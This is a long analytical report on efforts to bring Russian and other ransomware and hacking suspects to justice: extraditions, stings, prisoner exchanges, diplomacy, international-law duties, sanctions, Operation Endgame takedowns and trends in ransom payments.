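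RFE/RL's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* reports that Thai police arrested Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee, six days after he landed on 31 October, and took a laptop, a phone and a digital wallet from his hotel room. American prosecutors say that staff at his company stole emails from NATO governments on behalf of the Russian state. Russian diplomats visited him in prison, but Thailand extradited him to the United States. Raymond, of Reuters, reported Obrezko's first appearance in a Boston court on 9 June 2026, on a charge of conspiring to gain unauthorised access to computers. He has pleaded not guilty.

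Obrezko had some warning. Microsoft and the Dutch government each published a report on the hacking group in May 2025, and the FBI says he emailed a colleague within hours to arrange a meeting. But neither report named any individual, so he may have thought nobody had connected him with the group.

The country that makes the arrest holds its own extradition hearing, and the suspect can raise the usual objections. Irish police arrested Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian living in Cork, in July 2023 over attacks by the Conti gang. He argued that he could not get a fair trial in the United States because he was unable to obtain evidence and witnesses from Ukraine. SecurityWeek reported that he spent more than two years in custody before losing his appeal. He has since pleaded guilty in Tennessee to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

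If Lytvynenko had stayed in Ukraine, its constitution would have protected him from extradition, but Ukraine does extradite foreigners. In June 2025 it sent Karen Vardanyan, an Armenian, to the United States, where he pleaded guilty a year later to his part in the Ryuk ransomware attacks (Muncaster, 2026, *Hacker Extradited from Ukraine Pleads Guilty to Ryuk Ransomware Charge*).

Some governments hand over suspects without an extradition hearing. In 2014 the Maldives, which had no extradition treaty with the United States, expelled the Russian hacker Roman Seleznev and turned him over to American agents at the airport. Russia called the handover a kidnapping.

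### Four suspects sent to the United States in 2026

Obrezko was one of three Russians extradited to the United States that summer, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). The other two were extradited from Cyprus and Georgia.

Searzhudin Aktulaev's alleged crimes are the oldest. Prosecutors say that between June 2016 and November 2017 he and others used about 255 fake accounts to send malicious spreadsheets to some 80,000 users of a freelancing website. The files infected thousands of computers. CBN's *Russian national arrested in Cyprus has been indicted in US* dates the indictment to 1 June 2021. American law generally allows five years to bring charges like these, so prosecutors may have been trying to meet the deadline for the earliest messages. They kept the indictment sealed for five more years. Cyprus arrested Aktulaev in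 May 2025, its Supreme Court rejected his challenge, and he left for San Francisco on 28 August 2026. The most serious charge, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, carries up to 20 years in prison.

Sergei Filimonov's case moved much faster. Prosecutors accuse him of buying search advertisements from November 2023 to October 2025 that led bank customers to fake login pages. The FBI has confirmed losses of about $14.6 million. Warminsky (2026), in *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US*, reported that a grand jury indicted him on 4 November 2025 and that he pleaded not guilty in Atlanta to fraud and identity theft ten months later, after his extradition from the country of Georgia.

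In November 2026 Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh, to the United States. The US Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026) links the group he allegedly belonged to with two ransomware brands, INC and Lynx, and accuses it of extorting hospitals and schools. The group boasted of holding more than 70 million health records, and its ransom demands exceeded $500 million. Otto (2026), in *Alleged ransomware group member extradited from Italy to face US charges*, lists five charges, including conspiracy to launder money and threatening to publish intimate images, with a combined maximum sentence of 27 years.

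The table compares these cases with Lytvynenko's and that of Artem Stryzhak, a Ukrainian accused of using the Nefilim ransomware. The US Department of Justice describes Stryzhak's case in *Ukrainian National Extradited from Spain to Face Conspiracy to Use Ransomware Charge*.

| Suspect | Alleged crimes | Arrest | In US custody | Arrest to surrender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lytvynenko | 2020 to June 2022 | July 2023, Ireland | October 2025 | 27 months |
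| Stryzhak | Unclear | June 2024, Spain | April 2025 | 10 months |
| Aktulaev | June 2016 to November 2017 | May 2025, Cyprus | August 2026 | 15 months |
| Obrezko | 2024, possibly longer | November 2025, Thailand | By June 2026 | About 7 months |
| Filimonov | November 2023 to October 2025 | Unclear, Georgia | By September 2026 | Unclear |
| Khlynovskiy | Unclear | Unclear, Italy | By November 2026 | Unclear |

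Courts account for some of the delay, but in Aktulaev's case seven and a half years passed between the last alleged crime and the arrest. The wait can be longer. In 2012, American prosecutors indicted a member of the gang that used Evgeniy Bogachev's ZeuS malware, though they knew him only by a nickname. Krebs on Security (2025) identified him as a Ukrainian named Rybtsov and reported that police had arrested him in Italy. He was in American custody by November 2025, 13 years after the indictment.

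### The FBI's fake job interview

If a suspect has no plans to travel, investigators can give him a reason to. In 2000 the FBI was investigating a series of break-ins at American companies by hackers who then offered to fix the security holes for money. Agents identified one of them as Alexey Ivanov, from the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. When Russia did not respond to an American request for help, the FBI set up a fake company in Seattle, called Invita, and invited Ivanov to a job interview. He brought an associate, Vasily Gorshkov.

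On 10 November the two men demonstrated their skills on Invita's computers, which secretly recorded what they typed. Agents arrested them that day, used the recorded passwords to log in to the men's servers in Russia, and copied the files. They did this without a search warrant because they feared an accomplice would delete the evidence, but they obtained one before reading the files.

Gorshkov asked the court to exclude this evidence, but the judge refused in *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001). He held that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches did not cover a foreigner's property abroad, and that Russian law did not bind the agents. A jury convicted Gorshkov, and he received a three-year sentence. Ivanov pleaded guilty and received four years.

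In 2002 the FSB in Chelyabinsk opened a criminal case against one of the agents, Michael Schuler, for illegally accessing Russian computers. Nothing came of it, since the United States was not going to surrender an FBI agent over an investigation. But the complaint had some merit, because copying files from a server in Chelyabinsk is arguably police work on Russian territory, even if the agent is in Seattle.

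The episode may also help explain why Russia stayed out of the Budapest Convention. Russia had accepted cross-border access to data at the Moscow meeting, and the FBI copied the files 13 months later, which gave Russian officials a plausible reason to change their minds. The explanation is imperfect, because the convention would not have allowed what the FBI did.

Luring a suspect requires a convincing story, and Russian hackers learned from the Invita case to distrust American job offers. A lure can also offend the country where the arrest takes place. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors warns that some countries will not extradite a person whom the United States has tricked into entering their territory.

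### Rival requests from Russia

When another country arrests a Russian hacker for the United States, Russia often requests his extradition too. On 22 June 2023, Kazakhstan detained Nikita Kislitsin, a manager at the Russian cybersecurity company FACCT. The United States accused him of buying personal data that hackers had stolen in 2012 from Formspring, a social media site. According to Krebs on Security (2023), FACCT said his place on a Russian wanted list became known only on 28 June. A Russian court ordered his arrest in absentia, and Russia filed its own extradition request.

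By 1 August Kazakhstan had refused the American request to extradite Nikita Kislitsin and approved the Russian one, according to a Russian consular official cited in The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Rebuffs US Extradition Request for Russian Cybersecurity Expert* (2023). Meduza's *Kazakhstan reportedly hands over cybersecurity expert Nikita Kislitsin to Moscow* (2024) relayed Russian state media reports of the handover in early January 2024. Russian investigators accused him of breaking into a company's server in October 2022 and demanding cryptocurrency. It is unclear whether a court ever tried him.

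The Russian charges could be genuine, but the timing suggests that Russia either invented them or was in no hurry to pursue them until the Americans pursued theirs.

A rival request gives the country holding the suspect a lawful alternative to extraditing him to the United States. The European Convention on Extradition, which does not bind Kazakhstan, sets out what a state should consider when it receives two requests. The factors include how serious the crimes are and where they took place, the dates of the requests, the suspect's nationality, and whether he could later be extradited to the other country. Kislitsin's nationality favoured Russia. The date of the request favoured the United States, as did the possibility of later extradition, because Russia's constitution would prevent it from ever extraditing him, but a state that wants to please Russia can give nationality more weight.

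Russia often loses these contests over extradition. In 2015, Israel arrested Aleksei Burkov, who ran two exclusive hacking forums, at the request of the United States. Russia asked for him too. When Israel refused, Russia jailed an Israeli woman on drug charges to try to trade her for him, according to Krebs on Security's *Why Were the Russians So Set Against This Hacker Being Extradited?* (2019). Russia delayed the case by four years, but Israel eventually sent Burkov to the United States, where he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to nine years in prison.

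In *Russia's Extradition Wars Are Not What You Think They Are*, Uren (2023) cites five other such disputes going back to 2012. Gavin Wilde, an expert on Russian cyber operations, told Uren that Russia mainly wants the world to see it as America's equal, so it feels obliged to answer American requests with its own. He added that officials may worry about what some hackers know of their colleagues' links with criminals. This second motive would fit Burkov, who knew many criminals, better than it would fit Kislitsin.

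Uren expected Russia to lose more of these disputes, and thought Kislitsin's arrest might mean fewer countries were willing to shelter hackers. Kazakhstan, however, decided in Russia's favour. Georgia is a better example of the change he described. According to The Record, wanted hackers often flee to Armenia, Georgia or Kazakhstan, believing they will be safe there. But by mid-2023, before Filimonov's case, Georgia had already extradited a Russian malware seller to the United States. The IRS, the American tax agency, has since announced that Georgia is holding a Ukrainian and another Russian whom prosecutors also want.

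### Warnings to stay at home

In September 2013 Russia's foreign ministry advised citizens not to travel abroad, especially to countries that had extradition treaties with the United States, if they suspected that the United States might have a case against them. It repeated the advice in 2018 and complained that American agencies were "hunting" Russians around the world.

Hackers could not tell from a general warning whether they were named in a sealed indictment, and many kept travelling. In 2016 the Czech Republic arrested Yevgeny Nikulin, who had hacked LinkedIn, and in March 2021 Switzerland arrested Vladislav Klyushin, who had traded shares using stolen company announcements.

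RFE/RL reports that such arrests were common until 2021 and have been rarer since. The warnings probably did not cause the decline, because they came years before it. Since the invasion of Ukraine, most of Europe has closed its airspace to Russian airlines and made visas harder to get, so Russian hackers have had fewer chances to visit the countries most likely to arrest them. Three extraditions in one summer may mean that arrests are increasing again, or the timing may be a coincidence of court schedules.

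### Prisoner exchanges

Even after a conviction, a prisoner exchange may cut the sentence short. On 1 August 2024, Seleznev and Klyushin went home in an exchange that freed 15 people from Russia, including the American journalist Evan Gershkovich, according to New Lines' *The Story Behind a Russian Hacker's Arrest in the US*. Seleznev had served ten years of a 27-year sentence for a credit card fraud that caused more than $169 million in damage. Klyushin had been in custody for a little over three years of a nine-year sentence.

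At least two more exchanges have taken place since. In February 2025 the United States released Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, in return for Marc Fogel, an American teacher whom Russia had imprisoned for possessing marijuana.

In the other, the United States lost a suspect before it could try him. French police arrested Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport on 21 June 2025. The Americans suspected him of helping a ransomware group. A French court ordered his extradition in October, according to Charter 97's *Moscow And Paris Exchange Frenchman Vinatier For Russian Kasatkin* (2026). AP (2026) reported that France instead sent him to Russia on 8 January 2026 in exchange for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher who was serving a three-year sentence there and facing new espionage charges. Any country that arrests a Russian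 for the United States may already have a citizen in a Russian prison, or Russia may jail one soon after the arrest.

Dzmitry Naskavets, a former hacker from Belarus, told New Lines that the Kremlin's message to hackers is that it will "trade you back". Most of them would be unwise to rely on this. For example, a hacker who faces nine years in prison and has a 20% chance of being exchanged after three would serve an average of 7.8 years (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3), only 1.2 years less than the full sentence. A hacker with useful secrets or influential relatives, such as Seleznev, whose father was a member of the Russian parliament, may expect better odds.

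The greater harm from these prisoner exchanges falls on other people, because Russia has a reason to jail more foreigners if it can trade them for jailed hackers.

### How the risk adds up over many trips

Let *p* be the chance of arrest on one trip abroad. The chance of getting home safely from all of *n* trips is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one arrest is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses three invented values of *p*.

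| Trips | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 40 | 18% | 55% | 87% |

Prosecutors are willing to wait because the risk of arrest adds up over repeated trips. A hacker who takes two holidays a year, with a 2% risk of arrest on each, has about a one-in-three chance of being arrested within ten years.

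The formula assumes that the risk on each trip is independent of the others, which is often wrong. Suppose a hacker has a 10% chance of being under a sealed indictment and, if he is, a 20% chance of being arrested on each trip. His risk on the first trip is again 2%, but over 20 trips it is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that nobody is looking for him. Each safe return also gives him some reason to think he isn't under indictment. The risk varies by destination too, and a hacker who always goes to a country that ignores American requests faces almost none.

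Now suppose he knows *p* is 2%, that an arrest would cost him the equivalent of $2 million, and that a foreign holiday is worth $5,000 to him. Each trip has an expected cost of $40,000 (0.02 × $2 million), so he should stay at home. Giving up two holidays a year costs him $10,000. If he makes $200,000 a year from ransomware, he will carry on.

A higher *p* doesn't change this. As long as Russia leaves him alone, the most he can lose from the threat of arrest abroad is the value he places on travel, because he can avoid the risk by staying in Russia. The threat would make him give up crime only if he valued travel more than his criminal income.

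The threat of arrest while travelling is an even weaker deterrent for people who have already committed serious crimes. They can't regain their freedom to travel by retiring, because that doesn't cancel an old indictment, as Aktulaev discovered. The threat should work best on people who have not started committing crimes and hope to live abroad one day.

Many hackers do not reason like this. Ruslan Astamirov, a young Chechen who attacked at least 12 victims with LockBit ransomware, went to the Mexican border in 2023 to seek asylum in the United States, where the FBI was already looking for him. He told New Lines that he had known he might be arrested but had thought of himself as "a small fish" who would get a short sentence. Arresting people who misjudge the risk still stops them from committing crimes, even if it deters few others.

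Confinement to Russia may also make hackers easier for the FSB to recruit, as may have happened with Alexsey Belan.

### Who gets caught

The published totals are too broad to show how often this method succeeds. FBI director Kash Patel said in the announcement about Khlynovskiy that the bureau had obtained 157 extraditions and 84 other transfers of custody in 21 months, but these cover fugitives of every kind. The Justice Department's computer crime section counts more than 220 convictions since 2020, but these include intellectual property cases and presumably many convictions of Americans. Neither figure shows how many people prosecutors charged over the same period, and without that number nobody can work out what share reached a courtroom. Outsiders could not compile a complete list because some indictments are sealed.

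LockBit gives a rough idea of how many suspects end up in custody. By March 2025 American prosecutors had publicly charged seven people over it and had three in custody. One was Astamirov, and the others were a Russian-Canadian living in Canada and a Russian-Israeli developer whom Israel extradited. The alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, remained free despite a $10 million reward. Three out of seven is a high success rate for suspects with such strong links to Russia, but Britain's National Crime Agency estimated that LockBit had almost 200 affiliates, and most of them have faced no public charges.

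Many suspects whom police catch were living abroad rather than visiting. Lytvynenko had settled in Ireland. Vladimir Dunaev, whom prosecutors charged over the Trickbot malware, divided his time between Siberia and Southeast Asia before South Korea extradited him, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Extradited to United States to Face Charges*. To stay out of reach, people like them would have had to move, and possibly leave their families.

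Affiliates seem to get caught more often than leaders. Khoroshev wrote on a criminal forum that more than 70% of his partners were careless about security, and that seeing how police caught them made him feel safe. But there are far more affiliates than leaders. If a gang has one leader and 200 affiliates, and each has a 2% chance of arrest, we should expect police to arrest four affiliates and probably not the leader, even if the leader is no more careful than anyone else.

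Senior figures sometimes travel. Panin and Burkov went to prison in the United States, and Ptitsyn is accused of running Phobos, not just using it. In March 2026 the United States also secured the extradition of Hambardzum Minasyan, an Armenian accused of helping to develop and run RedLine, one of the most widely used password-stealing programs, according to the IRS's *Armenian man extradited to U.S. faces charges* (2026).

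This method misses suspects who live comfortably in Russia and face public charges. Rustam Gallyamov, the alleged leader of the Qakbot malware group, is from Moscow and is probably still in Russia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*. Prosecutors unsealed his indictment along with a lawsuit to seize more than $24 million in cryptocurrency. They gave up the chance of surprising him at an airport, but unlike Gallyamov, the money was within their reach.

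## Putting pressure on the state that shelters them

When a suspect stays in Russia and the police there do not pursue him, other governments can press Russia to arrest him, argue that international law obliges it to act, or make his business less profitable. In 2021 the United States tried talks between the two presidents, mainly about the ransomware gang REvil.

### The Geneva summit

On 7 May 2021, hackers using ransomware from a group called DarkSide locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid about $4.4 million. At the end of the month, REvil attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor, which paid $11 million. President Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind the Colonial attack, but that it had some responsibility to deal with criminals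 living in Russia.

A few days before his 16 June summit with Biden in Geneva, Vladimir Putin told state television that Russia would hand over cybercriminals if the United States did the same, The Moscow Times reported. Russia's ban on extraditing its own citizens ruled this out for most of the people the United States wanted. The White House soon said Biden was willing to prosecute people who attacked Russia from American soil, but not to exchange suspects.

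In Geneva, Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, that he said should be off limits. The two presidents agreed that their officials would discuss ransomware.

On 2 July REvil carried out its largest attack. It exploited a flaw in software made by Kaseya, an American company. Kaseya's customers use the software to manage other firms' computers, so the attack reached up to 1,500 businesses. A Swedish supermarket chain had to close hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working. REvil demanded $70 million for a key that would unlock all the victims' files.

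Biden telephoned Putin a week later. He told reporters he expected Russia to act against such attacks, even those it had not sponsored, if the United States supplied enough information about who was responsible. REvil's websites went offline four days after the call. Russian officials may have warned the gang, or its members may have decided to hide. The sites were back by September, when the FBI's deputy director said he had seen no sign of Russian action. In October the sites went down again, this time because the United States and its partners had hacked the gang's servers.

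### The arrests of January 2022

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses and detained members of REvil at the request of the United States. It listed 14 people and said it had seized 426 million roubles and 20 luxury cars. An American official said one of the detainees was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. According to SecurityWeek, eight people were to face charges.

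Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2022 a senior Russian security official said that the United States had closed the two countries' channel for discussing cybersecurity. Russian prosecutors went ahead with a much smaller case about stolen payment cards.

A court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025 but were released after the verdict because of time already spent in custody, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). They had been held for less than three and a half years, but Russian law generally counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony, so their time counted as just over five years. Recorded Future dates the arrests to 2023 and describes the sentences as suspended. Both details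 appear to be mistaken, so Russia treated these men less leniently than that report suggests.

Still, Russia convicted none of the eight over the ransomware attacks. The United States punished one of the people behind the Kaseya attack by waiting for him to travel. Poland arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, in October 2021 and extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him in 2024 to 13 years and seven months.

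### How much the pressure achieved

The REvil case is the best evidence that diplomatic pressure can lead Russia to arrest ransomware suspects. The FSB made the arrests seven months after the summit and cited the American request. According to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*, the victims in the card fraud case were mainly American, so harm to Russians does not explain the prosecution.

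But in the week of the arrests Russia was also negotiating with the United States and NATO over Ukraine, with its troops massed on the border. Detaining a few hackers would have been an easy way to show what good relations could offer. Russia may also have given up a gang that was already finished, since foreign agencies had penetrated REvil's servers and other criminals no longer trusted it. American pressure had a smaller effect on active gangs, and Conti kept extorting foreign companies throughout 2021.

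The larger case may have collapsed because Russian prosecutors needed evidence from American victims and servers, which they could not get once the channel closed. Or they may never have intended to try anyone for ransomware and used the American withdrawal as an excuse. They kept the men in custody for years when there was no longer any American goodwill to win, which is some evidence that the arrests were not purely for show. But the long detention could also reflect bureaucratic inertia, since releasing the suspects early would have meant admitting that the case was weak.

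Nobody can separate the effect of Biden's demands from that of the Ukraine talks on the basis of one case. But the timing does show a practical weakness in relying on diplomacy. Cooperation on cybercrime ended when the wider relationship broke down, because the United States was never going to overlook an invasion for the sake of a hacking case.

### Whether a state must stop attacks from its territory

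Biden's demand resembled what lawyers call due diligence, the expectation that a state should not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed on 11 norms for state behaviour online. One is that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful ..." involving information technology. The group described all 11 as voluntary and non-binding.

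This norm fits ransomware badly because it covers internationally wrongful acts, which are breaches of international law by a state. A gang that robs a company for money normally commits only an ordinary crime. Another, more useful norm asks states to respond to appropriate requests to mitigate attacks from their territory on another country's critical infrastructure. The Colonial Pipeline attack would qualify, but the theft of a law firm's files probably would not.

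The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) goes further, treating due diligence as a binding duty that also covers private groups. Nineteen international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, to work out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Under the manual, a state must take all feasible measures to end an operation from its territory if the operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences for it. The lawyers did not think a state had to monitor its networks to prevent such operations.

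They relied partly on the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, although nobody had proved who laid the mines, because no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states.

Governments disagree about whether this principle creates a legal duty online. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have said that it does. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation, and Britain took a similar view of cyberspace. Their position is surprising because ransomware gangs attack these two countries more than most. One possible reason is that criminals rent or hijack many American computers, so a binding duty would expose the United States to complaints as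 well. Russia could also invoke the duty against Ukraine over the call centres that defraud Russians.

### What the state has to know

A state breaches the duty only if it knows about the harmful activity. In the Corfu case the court refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled the waters. But it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, since a government can't easily investigate on another state's territory. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and the court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. The Tallinn Manual would also hold a state responsible if it should have known.

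A victim state can settle the question by notifying the other government. A later UN group, which again included Russia and the United States, agreed in May 2021 that a state notified in good faith should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and deal with the problem. The group did not expect states to watch all activity on their networks.

Knowledge would be fairly easy to prove against Russia. The United States has sent requests and published indictments, and Conti's leader heard from his government source that the police had an open case against the gang. Russia would also struggle to argue that it could not act, because its police quickly find hackers who rob Russian companies. A very poor state, or one that does not control part of its territory, would have a much better defence.

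The victim state would find it harder to show that the consequences were serious enough. An attack that closes a major pipeline may well meet that standard. A gang that takes $400,000 from each of a hundred companies does a lot of damage in total, but lawyers have not settled whether small attacks count together. The victim state must also identify a right of its own that the attack affected, since the immediate victims are usually private companies.

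### What an injured state may do in response

If one state breaks international law, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts permitted in order to make the other state comply. For example, if the United States broke into a gang's server in Moscow and disabled it, this would ordinarily violate Russian sovereignty, but it could be lawful if Russia had breached a duty to stop the gang.

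Rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 set conditions on how an injured state may respond. It must first call on the other state to comply, and must normally give notice of what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice if it needs to act urgently to protect its rights. The response must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force. It should be reversible where possible, and it must stop once the other state complies.

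Countermeasures are legal only against a state that has breached international law. If due diligence is only a voluntary norm, a state that ignores a ransomware gang has committed no breach, and countermeasures against it are illegal. The United States and Britain take this view of due diligence, so they lack this legal argument for hacking gangs' servers in Russia. A state could instead plead necessity, which doesn't require a breach, but only when an essential interest faces a grave and imminent danger. Necessity might justify acting to stop an ongoing attack on a hospital system, but not a plan to weaken a gang over several months.

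States may always take steps that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats, refusing visas, or freezing the property of named individuals. Western governments have mostly relied on these steps, perhaps because they can take them without first settling what the law of due diligence requires.

### Sanctions on criminals and their hosts

When the US Treasury sanctions someone, it freezes any property he has under American control and forbids Americans to do business with him. Many foreign banks also refuse to deal with him to keep their access to dollars. These measures may barely affect a hacker who lives in Russia and keeps his savings in cryptocurrency.

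Sanctions on a ransomware gang make it illegal for victims to pay, but they work only as long as victims can identify the gang. After the US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, allegedly led by Maksim Yakubets, in December 2019, negotiators and insurers became reluctant to handle payments to it. The gang responded by switching to ransomware with other names, including LockBit, so that victims could not tell whom they were paying.

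Hosting companies should be easier to hurt because they need internet connections, blocks of IP addresses and hardware, and they buy much of this from ordinary firms abroad that want to avoid breaking American law. On 1 July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza, the Russian bulletproof host, along with two subsidiaries, a British company, and four of Aeza's managers and owners.

Within about three weeks of being sanctioned, Aeza began moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, another British company. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November 2025, and the US Treasury also listed companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it said were helping Aeza evade the original sanctions. The governments took roughly four months to respond to the move, and registering a British company online cost £50 at the time. Aeza must still have lost money and customers, because a host that keeps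 changing its addresses is less dependable, but no public accounts show how much.

Sanctions do more when police can also reach the servers. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that LockBit's affiliates had used, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline in Amsterdam.

Occasionally sanctions seem to influence the sheltering state too, as when Russia arrested the staff of Cryptex a week after the American announcement.

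### Operation Endgame

Police can also seize equipment that criminals keep outside their haven. The largest such attempt against ransomware is Operation Endgame, a campaign by American, European and other police forces against the gangs' suppliers. A ransomware attack often begins with a small program called a loader or dropper, which gets onto a computer through a fake document or update and then installs other malware. Programs called infostealers collect passwords that criminals can sell to the gangs. The police seize the servers that control these programs or receive the data they steal.

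Fortune (2024) reported the first round, and Riehle (2024) listed the malware involved in *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers*. Eurojust, the EU's judicial agency, described the next three rounds in *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025), *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) and *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). The figures for the latest round come from Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. The table leaves out the Cryptex seizures of September 2024.

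| Round | Servers | Domains | Malware | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee | Four arrests |
| May 2025 | Over 300 | 650 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, Trickbot, WarmCookie | 20 arrest warrants, 18 people publicly named |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | One arrest |
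| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | None announced |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | Unclear |

In these rounds, the police have found servers easier to reach than people. They have taken down nearly 2,000 servers and announced five arrests, in Ukraine, Armenia and Greece. All 14 Gootloader servers that police seized in November 2026 were in the Netherlands, according to the Dutch police statement *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026). By then Gootloader had been active for about eight years, and Otto cites an American estimate that it had infected at least 25,000 computers and caused losses of $28.8 million.

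The police turned to publicity against suspects in Russia. Germany put 18 of them on the EU's most-wanted list in May 2025, and the campaign released videos aimed at particular criminals. Recorded Future thinks the videos were meant to frighten people into informing and to make gangs distrust their suppliers. The police lose little by publicizing a suspect who was unlikely to travel anyway.

Several of the targets came back. Police shut down Bumblebee in 2024 and acted against it again a year later, in a round that Eurojust said partly targeted successors of malware removed in 2024. DanaBot resurfaced within about six months, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. StealC lost servers in June 2026 and another 102 in November. Its operators may have rebuilt it, or police may have missed some servers in June.

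A takedown can be worthwhile even if the malware returns. If police disable a service every 150 days and it takes a hypothetical 30 days to recover, the service is offline a fifth of the time, and its operators must also pay for new servers and win back customers. Staying in Russia protects them from arrest abroad but not from these losses. However, police have to keep repeating the operation, and the losses shrink as the operators learn to recover faster.

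### Payments since 2023

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes the most widely used estimates of what ransomware victims pay. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives its totals for 2024 and 2025, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the share of victims who paid in earlier periods. Each total tends to rise after publication as the company links more wallets to gangs.

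| Year | First estimate | Later estimate | Victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million | Expected to reach about $900 million | 28% |

Based on the first estimate for each year, payments to the gangs fell by 26% in 2024 and then rose by about 1% in 2025. The 8% fall in 2025 described in press reports comes from comparing that year's first estimate with the revised one for 2024.

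The share of victims who paid fell sharply in 2025, while the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565. The size of the fall is questionable, though. If the company counts victims from the gangs' own announcements, every false claim adds a supposed victim who never paid and lowers the share.

There is no annual total for 2026 yet. Coveware, which negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, found that victims paid in just over 20% of incidents in the third quarter, close to the lowest rate it has recorded. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports an average payment of about $1 million, down 45% from the previous quarter, but a median of $400,000, up 167%. Both figures cover only the minority of its clients who paid, so a few unusual cases can change them substantially. Its clients are probably larger than the typical victim, which would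 explain why its median is so much higher than Chainalysis's.

### Attacks at a record high

Meanwhile, claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025. The gangs' websites listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, a quarterly record, according to the security company Check Point (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). Comparitech, a research firm, counted 2,627 that quarter, up 61% from a year earlier, but only 247 of the organisations on its list have confirmed an attack (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

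Many real victims never confirm an attack, so the true figure is somewhere in between. Some claims are plainly false. According to Recorded Future, a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 launched in January 2025 with 64 supposed victims, at least 56 of whom had already appeared on other gangs' lists.

A fall in payments can also raise the count, because gangs mostly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies and name everyone who refuses and nobody who pays. If the share who pay falls from 60% to 30%, the number of names rises from 400 to 700, a 75% increase with no extra attacks. This could account for much of the reported rise in 2025, but it can't explain the 27% increase that Comparitech found between the second and third quarters of 2026, since Coveware's payment rates rose slightly over the same period.

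### Why no single measure can take the credit

Payments fell in 2024, the year Endgame began, but other events may also have contributed. In February, British and American police took over LockBit's servers. In March, the leaders of another large gang, ALPHV, disappeared with a $22 million ransom, cheating the affiliate who had earned it. Companies were also improving their backups, and regulators were discouraging payments. Chainalysis attributes the fall to several of these causes together. Because they affected the whole ransomware market at about the same time, there is no unaffected group of countries or gangs to compare against.

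The average price of access to a hacked company fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ cited by The Record. Endgame targets the malware that criminals use to get into companies, so the price should have risen if it had made access scarce. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access. Prices are only a partial test, since demand may have weakened too, but they don't suggest that gangs have trouble getting in.

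Victims also had reasons to stop paying that were unrelated to the police. Gangs increasingly steal data without locking any computers, so a company that pays still has its files and gains only a promise that the thieves will delete their copies. Leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group exposed several companies that had paid to keep their breaches secret. Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler methods because this kind of extortion has become unreliable.

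Other changes may be hiding the benefits of enforcement. Coker suggests that AI is helping criminals attack faster and on a larger scale. If so, there might have been even more attacks in 2026 without Endgame, and a record quarter doesn't prove that the operation failed.

### How the gangs regrouped

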